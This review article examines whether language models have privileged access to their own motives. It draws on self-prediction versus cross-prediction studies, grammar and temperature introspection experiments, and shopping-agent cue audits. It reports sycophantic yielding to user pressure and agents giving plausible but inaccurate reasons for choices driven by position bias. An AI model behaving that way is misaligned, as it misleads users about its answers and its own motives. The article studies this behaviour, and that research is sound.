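# Privileged self-access and third-person inference when language models explain their own motives

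## What privileged access to a motive would be, and how it can be tested

When a large language model explains why it did something, it may draw on information that only it can reach, in which case it has privileged access to its own motive. It may instead use third-person inference, working out the motive as an informed outsider would, from its behaviour, its training data or general knowledge of how such systems act. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to learn about a model by asking it, because a guess that an outsider could have made adds nothing to what outsiders already know. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access so far as mixed.

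Suppose a customer shows a language model two listings for headphones. Price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications all match, but one listing ends with "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." The language model recommends that pair. When the customer asks why, it answers that many other people have bought them.

There is a good chance this answer is true. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) reports 113,472 trials of roughly this kind on seven models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. Six of the cue conditions tested each won at least 95% of trials at equal price. But even if the answer is true, we don't know how the model arrived at it. The model may have had some internal record of what tipped the choice and based its explanation on that. Or it may have compared two listings that differ by one sentence and named that sentence,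 which the customer could have done without asking.

Other causes are harder to guess from the listings. The same audit found that models pick the first-listed product too often. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), position still affected AI shopping agents' choices when the instructions told them to ignore it and asked what had made the chosen product superior. If an agent says it chose some headphones for their battery life, it may be giving a sensible case for the headphones but a poor account of its choice. Confident first-person wording doesn't help much in judging such an account. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 chatbot responses to product queries. ChatGPT stated a preference of its own in 79% of the responses that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini, but the recommended products often changed when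 the researchers repeated the request.

### What the terms mean

Here, a motive is the consideration or disposition that actually drove a choice. Researchers can test for one with a counterfactual input, in which they change the suspected cause, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the choice changes. By this test, a tendency to choose the first-listed product is as much a motive as a concern for sound quality, even though nobody would offer it as a reason.

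In a careful version of this test, Buecheler and colleagues put the added sentence on each of the two products equally often and showed the product that carried it first in half the trials, so that neither the product nor its place on the page could be mistaken for an effect of the sentence. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Sentences that had looked equally powerful at equal prices turned out to differ in strength, with some offsetting a premium of 1.6% and others 21.4%. So an explanation can be right about whether a motive is present but wrong about how strong it is. Because the models' answers involve some randomness and the audit averages over many of them, it can show how far a sentence raises the chance of a recommendation, but not whether a particular recommendation would have gone the other way without it.

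Privileged access is a way of knowing about oneself that an outside observer with the same external evidence does not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to go by your face, your words or a measurement. For language models, the paper gives a stricter definition. A model has privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, while an observer who knows only the input and output text cannot. Most of those states are activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. In the headphones case, someone reading the conversation can see the listings and the recommendation, but not the activations that led from one to the other.

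A person can know something about herself because it is true, without having privileged access to it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping subject's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She correctly says that she has a fever, but anyone else in the room could read the thermometer and say the same. Song and colleagues therefore ask whether a system can learn about its own states more reliably than any third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They limit the computation because an outsider with unlimited resources could inspect the model's internals and measure whatever the model was supposed to know privately.

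Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, accept any accurate report caused by the state it describes. Song and colleagues require privileged access, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, hold that even privileged access is not enough.

The fever example also shows why it helps to ask separately whether a self-report is accurate, whether it rests on privileged access, and whether it concerns a motive. The subject reports her fever accurately but has no privileged access to it, and a fever is not a motive. A model, by contrast, might have excellent privileged access to how confident it is in an answer but none to what made it choose that answer.

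### Three tasks that are easy to run together

Experimenters have asked models to predict their own behaviour, describe a standing tendency, and name the cause of a particular choice. These tasks are quite different, though people often discuss the results together as evidence for or against "self-knowledge".

Prediction is the simplest test to score. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) put a prompt inside a hypothetical question and asked a model to predict some property of its answer, such as whether the number it produced would be even or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then ran the prompt by itself and compared the model's answer with its prediction. The model had to make its prediction without a reasoning trace (also called chain of thought), the text a model writes while working towards its answer, because the researchers supposed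 that basic introspection would not depend on one. Leaving out the trace also helps the comparison with outsiders isolate privileged access, because an outsider could read the trace too.

A correct prediction does not include the reason for the answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) object that a model could do the prediction task by computing the answer it would give, inspecting that answer for the property in question, and reporting the property, without representing anything about what produced the answer. Our shopping model might predict perfectly that it will recommend the left-hand headphones without representing their position as the reason.

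To test what a model says about a standing tendency, such as an inclination to take risks, experimenters need to know the right answer beforehand. They usually ensure this by inducing the tendency themselves through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Some fine-tuning leaves the model's original weights (the numbers fixed by earlier training) unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called a LoRA adapter. Experimenters can then remove the adapter to see what the model does without it.

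Plunkett and colleagues describe an experiment of this type by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models could then describe their own tendency correctly, with no cue to it in the prompt. They may have had access to the tendency, or the training may have separately made them take risks and describe themselves as risk-takers. Even a correct description of a tendency does not explain every choice a model makes. A risk-seeking model may, for example, choose a safe bond because it was listed first.

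The customer wanted the model to name the cause of a particular choice. To do so, the model must pick out what mattered on that occasion, and an experimenter checking its answer must find that out independently, usually with a counterfactual. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions, such as choosing between condos, according to random weights on features like floor area and ceiling height, and then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. Those weights are much more specific than a taste for risk, but they still describe how a model makes a kind of decision rather than the cause of a particular choice. As Singh and colleagues note, a model could give such a description from stored knowledge about itself, without monitoring anything while it decides.

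So success at predicting choices does not guarantee success at explaining them. A model could also be right about what moved it each time and still predict its choices badly, if the considerations were closely balanced and chance often decided the outcome.

Naming the cause is also the task closest to what some philosophers require of a reflective agent. Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) describes a person who finds in herself a strong impulse to act. "I back up and bring that impulse into view," she writes. The impulse then no longer settles what she will do, and she can ask whether it is really a reason to act. To ask this, she must be aware of the motive she is assessing, a requirement called the awareness condition. If a model recommended some headphones because they came first, but considers whether popularity is a good reason to recommend them, it is not assessing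 its motive. Korsgaard's later essay *Acting for a Reason* (2008) holds that being moved by a practical reason includes being conscious that it is appropriate to be moved in that way. Harry Frankfurt, whose account she regards as close to her own, uses the word "wanton" for a creature that has no will about which of its desires should move it to act. Korsgaard thinks our knowledge of our own mental states is no more certain than our knowledge of other things, and the condition as she states it leaves open whether awareness needs privileged access.

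### The outside observer

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking passers-by to judge four identical pairs of stockings. The right-most pair was preferred to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson proposed comparing such self-reports with the guesses of people who were never in the experiment. By their criterion, a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the observers' guesses. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a job applicant's file, rated her, and said how far each of five details, such as her looks or a cup of coffee she had spilled, had affected each rating. Observers guessed at the same influences from a bare summary of the details. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses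 correlated .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports were nearly worthless (−.31, .14 and .11), and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common theories about what influences a judgment.

With language models, the observer is usually an outside model, meaning a second model that is given evidence about the target model. The target's self-advantage is its accuracy about itself minus the outside model's accuracy about it, when both are given the same evidence.

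Suppose a model makes 200 choices, each driven by one of two cues. Each cue is the cause in half of the cases, so guessing scores 50%. The model and an outside model both name the cue behind each choice.

| Invented result | Model about itself | Outside model | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie at high accuracy | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Model ahead | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Tie near chance | 51% | 51% | 0 points |

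When the model and an outside observer both score 70%, the model's explanations are still useful, because they are right far more often than chance. Equal scores give no evidence of privileged access, since the observer did just as well without it, but they don't show that the model lacks access either. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a reply to Nisbett and Wilson, objects that similarity between subjects and observers is a confounded test of whether subjects have access. Here, a model that used privileged access and an outsider that guessed well might both score 70%.

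Comparing a model's errors about its own motives with an outside observer's errors may help to distinguish privileged access from inference. If the model and the observer are each right on 70% of two-choice questions and their errors are unrelated, they will give the same answer in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Agreement well above that would suggest that they reason in the same way, although it could also arise because some questions are easier than others. In the Nisbett and Bellows study, the participants' reports correlated between .77 and .99 with the observers' guesses, even for the ratings where both groups were wrong. If the participants were consulting their own minds, it is hard to see why they would make the same errors as people who weren't there.

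Now suppose the outside model scores only 55%, 15 points below the target. The target's reports then contain something the outsider failed to extract from the same evidence, as we would expect if the target had privileged access. Several other explanations need to be excluded first. The gap could be luck. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, its standard error is just under 5 points with 200 questions, but about 15 points with 20. The two models may also have had different evidence. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people sometimes beat observers because they know private facts, such as their own history or what they were attending to, but deny that this is access to the process behind a judgment. A model that had read instructions hidden from the outsider would have the same kind of advantage. Finally, the outsider may be bad at the task, or it may do worse because it is less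 similar to the target than the target is to itself.

The tie near chance shows the same zero self-advantage as the tie at 70%, but here neither the model nor the outsider can reliably identify the cause. If the model has any access to the cause, that access isn't reaching its reports. A customer could sensibly rely on the explanations of the 70% model (or ask the outsider instead), but should ignore those of the 51% model. Song and colleagues found a tie near chance in June 2025, in an experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model to write a sentence and then say whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models that judged the same sentences. Temperature is not a motive, so the result bears on access in general and only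 indirectly on explanations of choice. It also doesn't show whether a different question would have revealed more.

The chance level depends on the questions. Binder and colleagues compare their models with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always answering "even" is 80% accurate and requires no insight into any particular case. In the invented example, if one of the two cues had been the real cause in 70% of the choices, anyone who named that cue every time would have scored 70%, and the tied scores, though high, would have been at chance level.

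## A model predicting itself against another model trained on its outputs

An outside model is a fair comparison only if it has had a good chance to learn how the target behaves. In *Looking Inward* (October 2024; ICLR 2025), Binder and colleagues therefore trained the outside model on thousands of the target's own answers. They call the outside model's attempt to predict the target cross-prediction, and comparing it with the target's self-prediction has become the standard test of privileged access in language models. The results are now dated, since they come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, none of them newer than the summer of 2024. Current models may do better or worse.

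### Defining introspection by what an outsider lacks

Binder and colleagues define introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that nobody could derive, by logic or induction, from its training data alone. Their test for it has two conditions. The model must report the fact correctly when asked, and a stronger model that has the first model's training data must fail to report it when asked the same question. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" doesn't qualify, because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is a fact about the model, but it probably doesn't qualify either, since GPT-4o likely learned it from fine-tuning or its prompt.

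The definition excludes some sources of knowledge but doesn't specify what the source must be. In the abstract of the October 2024 version, Binder and colleagues also described introspective knowledge as originating from internal states, but the abstract of the ICLR version omits that phrase. The ICLR wording fits the experiment better, because comparing two models can show that the outside model was missing something but can't trace the target's answer back to the state it came from.

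Even the narrower claim depends on Binder and colleagues' assumption that the outside model's examples of the target's behaviour were about as useful for this purpose as the target's full training data, which it did not have. They also acknowledge that one outside model's failure to derive a fact doesn't prove that no outside model could, since a better one might have succeeded.

### One question from prompt to score

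The researchers first collected a target model's answers to six kinds of prompt. These asked it to finish a sentence from Wikipedia, continue a list of countries or colours, answer a science question, or respond to a dilemma about gaining wealth or power. From these answers they made about 30,000 training examples, each pairing a hypothetical question about a property of the target's answer with the correct response. They kept six other datasets for testing: sentences from stories, lists of animals, lists of English words, exam questions, choices between short-term and long-term gain, and choices between self-preservation and helping others.

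One of the animal prompts is "What's the next animal? Fish, Dog, Panda." After training Llama on its own answers, the researchers ask it what the second character of its response to this prompt would be. Suppose it replies "i". In a separate conversation, they give Llama the prompt by itself, with the temperature at zero to minimise randomness. If Llama answers "Lion", its prediction was right. GPT-4o, after training on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, gets the same question about Llama. If it predicts "Horse" and so replies "o", it is wrong.

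Asking for the second character makes it harder for a model to succeed by ignoring the hypothetical wording and answering the original prompt, as it could if the question were simply "What would you answer?" The ban on reasoning traces has a similar purpose. A model that could write "Lion" first would only need to copy a letter from it. Without a reasoning trace, it has to choose an animal and find the letter before it writes anything.

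The training gave GPT-4o a small advantage in predicting Llama. Self-prediction training slightly changes how a model behaves, so the researchers trained GPT-4o on the answers Llama gave after that training, which reflected the behaviour GPT-4o would have to predict. GPT-4o was also the more capable model. The researchers then trained Llama to predict GPT-4o, because a difference in general ability can't explain both results if each model predicts itself better than the other does.

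### How large the advantage was

Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. The advantage of self-prediction was about 17 percentage points for Llama and 13 for GPT-4o, but only 0.8 for GPT-3.5. None of the accuracies is high, partly because many questions ask for a particular letter or word and so have many possible answers.

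These abilities appeared only after training. Before it, GPT-4o scored 32.6% and Llama 26.4%, about what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The scores were low partly because the untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error. The improvement with training therefore reflects both a greater willingness to answer and a greater ability to predict. Refusals have little effect on the gap between self-prediction and cross-prediction, since models rarely refused after either kind of training. But an ordinary chatbot asked what it would do hasn't had the training that produced these improvements.

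Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's outputs did not close the gap. Its accuracy about Llama rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 35.2% with 10,000, and was still 35.1% with 30,000. That is slightly higher than in the main comparison but more than 13 points below Llama's accuracy about itself. Rewording the questions to refer to "another model" instead of "you" also made little difference. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy about GPT-4 only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 scored 48.6% on itself. These results don't settle whether the remaining gap comes from privileged access or from the target model resembling itself more closely than any other model does.

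The self-trained models' predictions also partly reflected how likely their various answers were. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%. The second letter is then "a" in 70% of runs, so a well-calibrated predictor would say "a" 70% of the time. On questions like this, the average gap between the predicted and actual frequencies was 8.7 percentage points for Llama after training on itself, 21.3 for GPT-4o after training on Llama, and 23.0 for Llama without training. Llama's predictions reflected these likelihoods even though the training examples recorded only one answer per prompt, produced at temperature zero, and so gave no direct information about how likely the alternatives were.

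A further experiment tested whether self-prediction training had merely taught the models a fixed description of themselves. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o again on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new examples contained only direct answers, with no hypothetical questions, but they also changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts. On unseen prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%. For GPT-4 the figures were 33.6% and 12.2%, and for Llama 30.4% and 19.5%.

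This is good evidence against a memorised self-description, which would have kept predicting the old behaviour. It is weaker evidence of privileged access, because the comparison did not include an outside model. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to shift in the same way on new prompts. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The ability was also fragile, since the models lost it when fine-tuned on more of Claude's answers.

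### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their own behaviour by self-simulation. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model would first compute the word it would produce, say "Fuji", and then extract the "u", without writing "Fuji" down. This would explain why a model's predictions change when its behaviour does, since whatever changed the answer would also change the simulated answer. It would also explain the calibration, if the model simulates a range of possible answers and not just the most likely one. The researchers present this as speculation. They inferred it from the models' outputs and did not examine the activations.

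Self-simulation ought to fail on long outputs, because a language model produces text one piece at a time and each piece depends on those before it. A model can predict the first word of its response by simulating one short step, but to predict the third word it has to work out all three in order without writing any of them. Llama's accuracy was 67.3% for the first word, 12.2% for the second and 6.1% for the third, and GPT-4o's fell almost as steeply. Most models also failed to beat the most-common-answer baseline when asked to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write would be positive. This pattern is consistent with self-simulation but doesn't establish it, because later words are harder for any predictor.

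If the explanation is right, this kind of access covers choices that a model could state immediately, such as A or B. It would help much less with an AI agent that compares ten products over several pages before picking one.

A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the study, objected that the direct answer and the prediction come from very similar processes in the model. One of the researchers replied that this was quite possible, and that the team claimed only that the results met its definition of introspection, not that the models did anything "very self-aware and sophisticated". This defence seems fair, because a simple mechanism can still give a model an advantage over outsiders.

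Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition that also considers how much computation the outsider needs. Someone with access to Llama could give it the animal prompt, read "Lion" and take the second letter. This would take about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question, with almost no risk of error. If that counts as a method available to a third party, self-prediction fails the stricter definition, even though Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o does.

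### From predicting a choice to knowing its cause

The questions about money and short-term gain seem closest to questions about motives. One test item describes a plan to boost this quarter's profits by cutting corners on quality, and the model has to predict whether it would choose this short-term option. Binder and colleagues group such items with those about wealth, power and self-preservation as questions of "ethical stance", and report one score for the whole group. Wealth-seeking was one of the training topics, so the scores on unseen datasets come from the questions about short-term gain and self-preservation.

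| Ethical stance, unseen datasets | GPT-4o | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about itself before training | 78.0% | 60.4% |
| Accuracy about itself after training | 86.8% | 72.7% |
| Average calibration error, self-prediction | 6.9 points | 25.3 points |
| Average calibration error, cross-prediction | 42.4 points | 19.5 points |
| Predictions matching new behaviour after it changed | 76.0% | 61.3% |

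The accuracies are high, but each question has only two options, so a model that nearly always rejects the short-term option could score well by always predicting that it would. Calibration is more informative. GPT-4o's predictions about itself were far better calibrated than the outsider's, but Llama's were somewhat worse calibrated than the outsider's and no better than without training. So the advantage both models had in predicting letters and words did not reliably extend to choices that resemble motives.

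The last row needs similar caution. It covers only prompts where the choice had flipped, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored well above that, at 76.0%. But a general shift in how it described itself could have produced much of the score if the answers from Claude pushed most of its choices in the same direction.

Plunkett and colleagues object that a model that predicted all such choices perfectly might still be unable to identify their causes. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment could perhaps have predicted that they would take the right-most pair by imagining the display, without suspecting that its position affected their choice. Similarly, self-simulation gives the model an answer without a record of what produced it.

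A better case for self-prediction as a route to motives is that a model could use it to run experiments on itself. A model asked why it recommended the first-listed headphones could simulate its answer with the listings swapped. If it predicts that it would recommend the other pair, which is now first, it has evidence that position drove the choice. The model would get the simulated answers through privileged access, then draw its conclusion by the same reasoning an outsider would apply to real answers. This method is coherent and would meet the counterfactual standard for a motive.

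It would require very accurate predictions, however. If a model is right about 86.8% of its two-way choices, as GPT-4o was on ethical stance, and its errors on the two versions of a prompt are unrelated, it will be right about whether the swap changes its choice in 77% of cases (0.868² + 0.132²). If the swap changes the choice one time in ten, only about 27% of the changes it predicts will be real. In practice, a model may tend to make the same prediction for two nearly identical prompts, which would reduce false alarms but make it miss real changes. It would also have to think of swapping the listings, and the shoppers who never mentioned position would have had no reason to try that. Anyone with access to the model could instead run both versions and compare the answers.

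Binder and colleagues don't claim that their models do any of this when asked for a reason. They raise the possibility that a model can predict its behaviour in concrete scenarios but cannot state its more general objectives through introspection.

### Pressure from the user

Language models often give way when a user questions a correct answer, which researchers call a form of sycophancy. To test whether a model can predict this, researchers ask it whether it would change its answer to a multiple-choice question if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Giving way counts as a motive here because the model would have kept its answer without the pressure. When Binder and colleagues tried this in early experiments, it was one of the questions on which most models failed to beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer. They left it out of the comparison with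 outside models because they could not look for a self-advantage where models couldn't predict themselves at all.

Self-simulation might work poorly here, because a model under pressure may begin with an apology and state its new answer only several words later. The poor predictions don't rule out that models have privileged access to their own sycophancy, but they mean that a user could learn very little by asking most of these models whether they would hold firm.

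The study also tests whether a model knows what caused its answer. A user mentions that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model answers B. The user then asks whether the model would have answered differently if nobody had mentioned B. In this hint setting, experimenters plant a cue and remove it to see whether the answer depended on it. A customer who asks a shopping assistant why it recommended something needs to know what caused the recommendation, and an agent assessing its own motive needs to know what caused its action.

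Binder and colleagues found that self-prediction training didn't significantly improve GPT-4o's ability to detect influences on its answers or judge whether they were correct. They compared three versions of the model: the original, one trained to predict itself, and a control trained on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt. They tested whether each version could detect the influence of a planted opinion, tell whether it would yield to "Are you sure?", and judge whether its own answer was correct. All nine scores fell between 47% and 55%. GPT-4o had learned to predict properties such as letters, words and A-or-B choices, but not the effects of hints. The result therefore shows that the skill didn't carry over to these tests. The experiment didn't test direct training on hints, which later experimenters have tried.

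The skill didn't carry over to most other kinds of self-knowledge either. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, the self-trained GPT-4o scored 0.48, compared with 0.47 for the original and 0.49 for the control. One exception was a task in which the model predicts which tokens (words or pieces of words) it would produce. The self-trained model scored 0.41 on it and the other two 0.26, but this is nearly the task it had trained on. Self-prediction training also didn't make copies of GPT-4o any good at choosing the same answer without communicating, even though a model that can simulate its own answers would need only to predict what its copy would say.

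## Whether the advantage is access or only similarity

After training on the same kind of examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers about 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted them. Llama may have used some internal state that GPT-4o couldn't access, but similarity alone could also produce the gap. Llama shares all its earlier training, habits and blind spots with the model it is predicting, and thousands of example answers may not be enough to teach these to a different model. If similarity explains the gap, a separate model nearly identical to Llama would predict Llama's answers almost as well as Llama does, without access to any of Llama's internal states.

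Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose every model predicts others by working out what it would say. When the target would give the same answer, its prediction is right 50% of the time. When the target would answer differently, it is still right 20% of the time, because two different words sometimes share a letter. A model always agrees with itself, so it scores 50% on itself. An outside model that agrees with the target on 40% of prompts scores 32% (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20), which leaves a self-advantage of 18 points. An outside model that agrees on 95% of prompts scores 48.5%, and the advantage falls to 1.5 points.

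If two models agree on a share *q* of prompts, and the outsider's accuracy is *s* where they agree and *c* where they don't, the self-advantage is (1 − *q*)(*s* − *c*). This advantage shrinks to zero as the outsider approaches a perfect copy, even though the target still predicts itself in the same way. We can therefore infer little about the cause of a gap between two very different models. To learn more, experimenters need to test outsiders that resemble the target to different degrees.

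### Grammar questions put to near-copies

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used such outsiders in their experiment in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Some of the OLMo models differed only in the random numbers that training started from, so they were about as similar as separately trained models can be. Unlike Binder and colleagues, the researchers did not fine-tune any models.

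They compared two ways of finding out which of two sentences a model prefers, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The direct method calculates log P(first) − log P(second), which is positive when the model gives the first sentence the higher probability. The other method asks the model a question, such as which sentence is better English, and compares the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". They used eight wordings, and when a question showed both sentences, they asked it in both orders and averaged the results.

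A model's probabilities can be measured without asking it anything, so they can serve as the standard for checking its answers. If a model consults its own knowledge of English when it answers, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than another model's, even a very similar model's. To test this, the researchers took every pairing of models A and B, including A with itself, and correlated A's answers with B's probabilities. They had 1,048 sentence pairs but used only the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because models differ little on easy pairs.

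They then controlled for similarity in two ways. One was a ranking by kinship: the model itself, a version with a different random start, the same model before or after instruction training, another member of the family, and an unrelated model. The other was the correlation between the two models' direct preferences. A regression combined them:

correlation(A's answers, B's probabilities) = constant + *b* × correlation(A's probabilities, B's probabilities) + effect of kinship

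The self-pairings were the baseline. If models had privileged access, the kinship effects for all other pairings would be negative, because an outsider would do worse than expected from its similarity to the target.

When models were compared solely by how closely they were related to the target, only unrelated models did significantly worse than the target itself, and the difference was just 0.03. When the regression also included measured similarity, which had a clear effect (*b* = 0.10), unrelated models and other family members scored 0.05 higher than the target. The closest relatives did not differ significantly from the target. The results were the same among the largest models alone.

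Questions about grammar might require unusually sophisticated self-knowledge, so a second experiment had models choose which of two words better continued a text. It used 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no correct answers, so two models couldn't agree on these merely because both were right. Again, the self-pairings had no advantage beyond what similarity explained.

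This is good evidence that these models made no special use of their own probabilities when they answered questions about English. The probabilities of fairly distant models in the same family matched the target's answers about as well as the target's own did. The answers were only weakly related to any model's probabilities. In the grammar experiment, the correlations never exceeded 0.25, even when the answers and probabilities came from the same model.

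Song and colleagues' finding is weaker evidence against the self-prediction result. "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, and a model trained on grammar books need not answer it by reporting its own probabilities. Binder and colleagues asked models about their own answers and trained them on such questions. Song and colleagues themselves suggest that the findings may differ because of this training and the lack of a control for similarity.

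The control uses a straight line fitted largely to less similar pairs to predict the result for self-pairings, which all have a similarity of exactly 1. If the true relationship levels off near 1, self-pairings will fall below the line whether or not models have access. Comparing models that differ only in their random start avoids this problem, but those models had almost the same direct preferences, and when *q* is that close to 1, there is hardly any gap to detect.

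### Guessing the temperature

Comşa and Shanahan count a model's self-report as introspection if it is accurate and caused by the internal state or mechanism it describes, so their definition doesn't require a comparison with outsiders. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, they apply it to two examples from Google's Gemini models, collected in late 2024.

In Comşa and Shanahan's first example, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. They reject this description as an imitation of how people describe writing. In their second example, Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote a sentence about elephants and judged whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low", because the sentence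 was plain and factual. At a high setting, it wrote something about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". They consider this a minimal kind of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the verdict. They used the examples to clarify the concept and didn't measure how often such verdicts are right.

Song and colleagues, who ran the grammar study, worked with Harvey Lederman to measure whether models' reports of their temperature depend on the real setting. Their paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, was on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The tie near chance that they found in June 2025 came from the second of two experiments. In the first, they asked the same four models for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures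 from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. So any causal link from temperature to report was too weak to make the reports reliable.

The second experiment added outside judges. It used sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, so a judge who guessed would be right about half the time.

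| Condition | Who judges | What the judge has to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The model that wrote the sentence, in the same response | The prompt, the sentence and its own current state | No better than chance |
| Within-model prediction | The same model in a new conversation | The prompt and the sentence | No better than chance |
| Across-model prediction | A different model | The prompt and the sentence | No better than chance |

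The design separates access from similarity because the judge in within-model prediction is in effect a perfect copy of the writer. If self-reflection had beaten within-model prediction, the run that wrote the sentence would have had information that the copy couldn't recover from the text. If within-model prediction had beaten across-model prediction, similarity would have helped. Song and colleagues found no advantage from either access or similarity.

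However, temperature is an awkward state to ask about because it changes how the system picks a word after the model has computed the probabilities, so the model never processes the setting itself. The model could still infer a high temperature if the text contained words it would have given a low probability. A copy could do this equally well and a different model somewhat less well. None of the four models seems to have made this inference, but that doesn't tell us whether they have access to states that take part in their computations.

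The same paper's stricter definition of introspection requires a model to learn about its states more reliably than a third party "without special knowledge of the situation" could with the same computation or less. Gemini's judgment of its elephant sentence doesn't meet this definition, because anyone could request a sentence, read it and judge it with the same computation. A model would meet it by reporting a setting that an outsider could find only by laboriously examining the model's internals. Under this definition, self-knowledge would be useful because it would save outsiders work. The definition also makes introspection depend partly on what outsiders can do, which matters when the outsider is a copy of the model.

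### Newer comparisons between models

The grammar study left open whether newer models have an advantage without fine-tuning. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, defines introspection as accurately computing some property of one's own policy, the rule a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. The benchmark has four tasks, which models must complete without reasoning traces. A model must predict a particular word of its answer, predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through, identify which of several similar prompts produced a text, and write clues from which a new copy of itself can guess a secret word. The models included Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, both newer than any model Binder and colleagues tested. On average, models predicted themselves better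 than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021).

This suggests that a self-advantage doesn't depend on special training, but it doesn't answer the similarity objection. The comparison included no near-copies and didn't measure how alike the models were. The outside models also hadn't trained on the target's answers, so they had less information about it than GPT-4o had about Llama. The researchers chose tasks on which different models gave very different outputs, so that no model could succeed by recalling a standard answer. This precaution was sensible, but it lowers *q*, which enlarges the gap that resemblance alone would produce. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the clue-writing task, which practically measures resemblance. If a model associates "trunk" with elephants, so does its copy, and the guess will succeed without either of them examining itself.

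Naphade and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reason through each ethical dilemma repeatedly and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two possible actions across runs. They also asked it, without reasoning, for an immediate verdict and for a prediction of the verdict it would reach after reasoning. The predictions were much closer to the reasoned verdicts than the immediate verdicts were, so GPT-5.2 was not just repeating its immediate verdict when asked for a prediction.

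But the model may not have drawn on self-knowledge either. Another model might have predicted equally well where careful thought about the dilemma would lead, and this comparison included no other model. When the researchers examined the activations of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma. They conjecture that this produced a broader and more careful analysis. If so, better analysis of the dilemma, rather than self-knowledge, may have brought the model's prediction closer to its reasoned verdict.

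A control for similarity can also hide access that exists. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations as it read a question, then trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether the model would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained classifiers to predict whether that same model would answer correctly from the activations of other models reading the question. The three main models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

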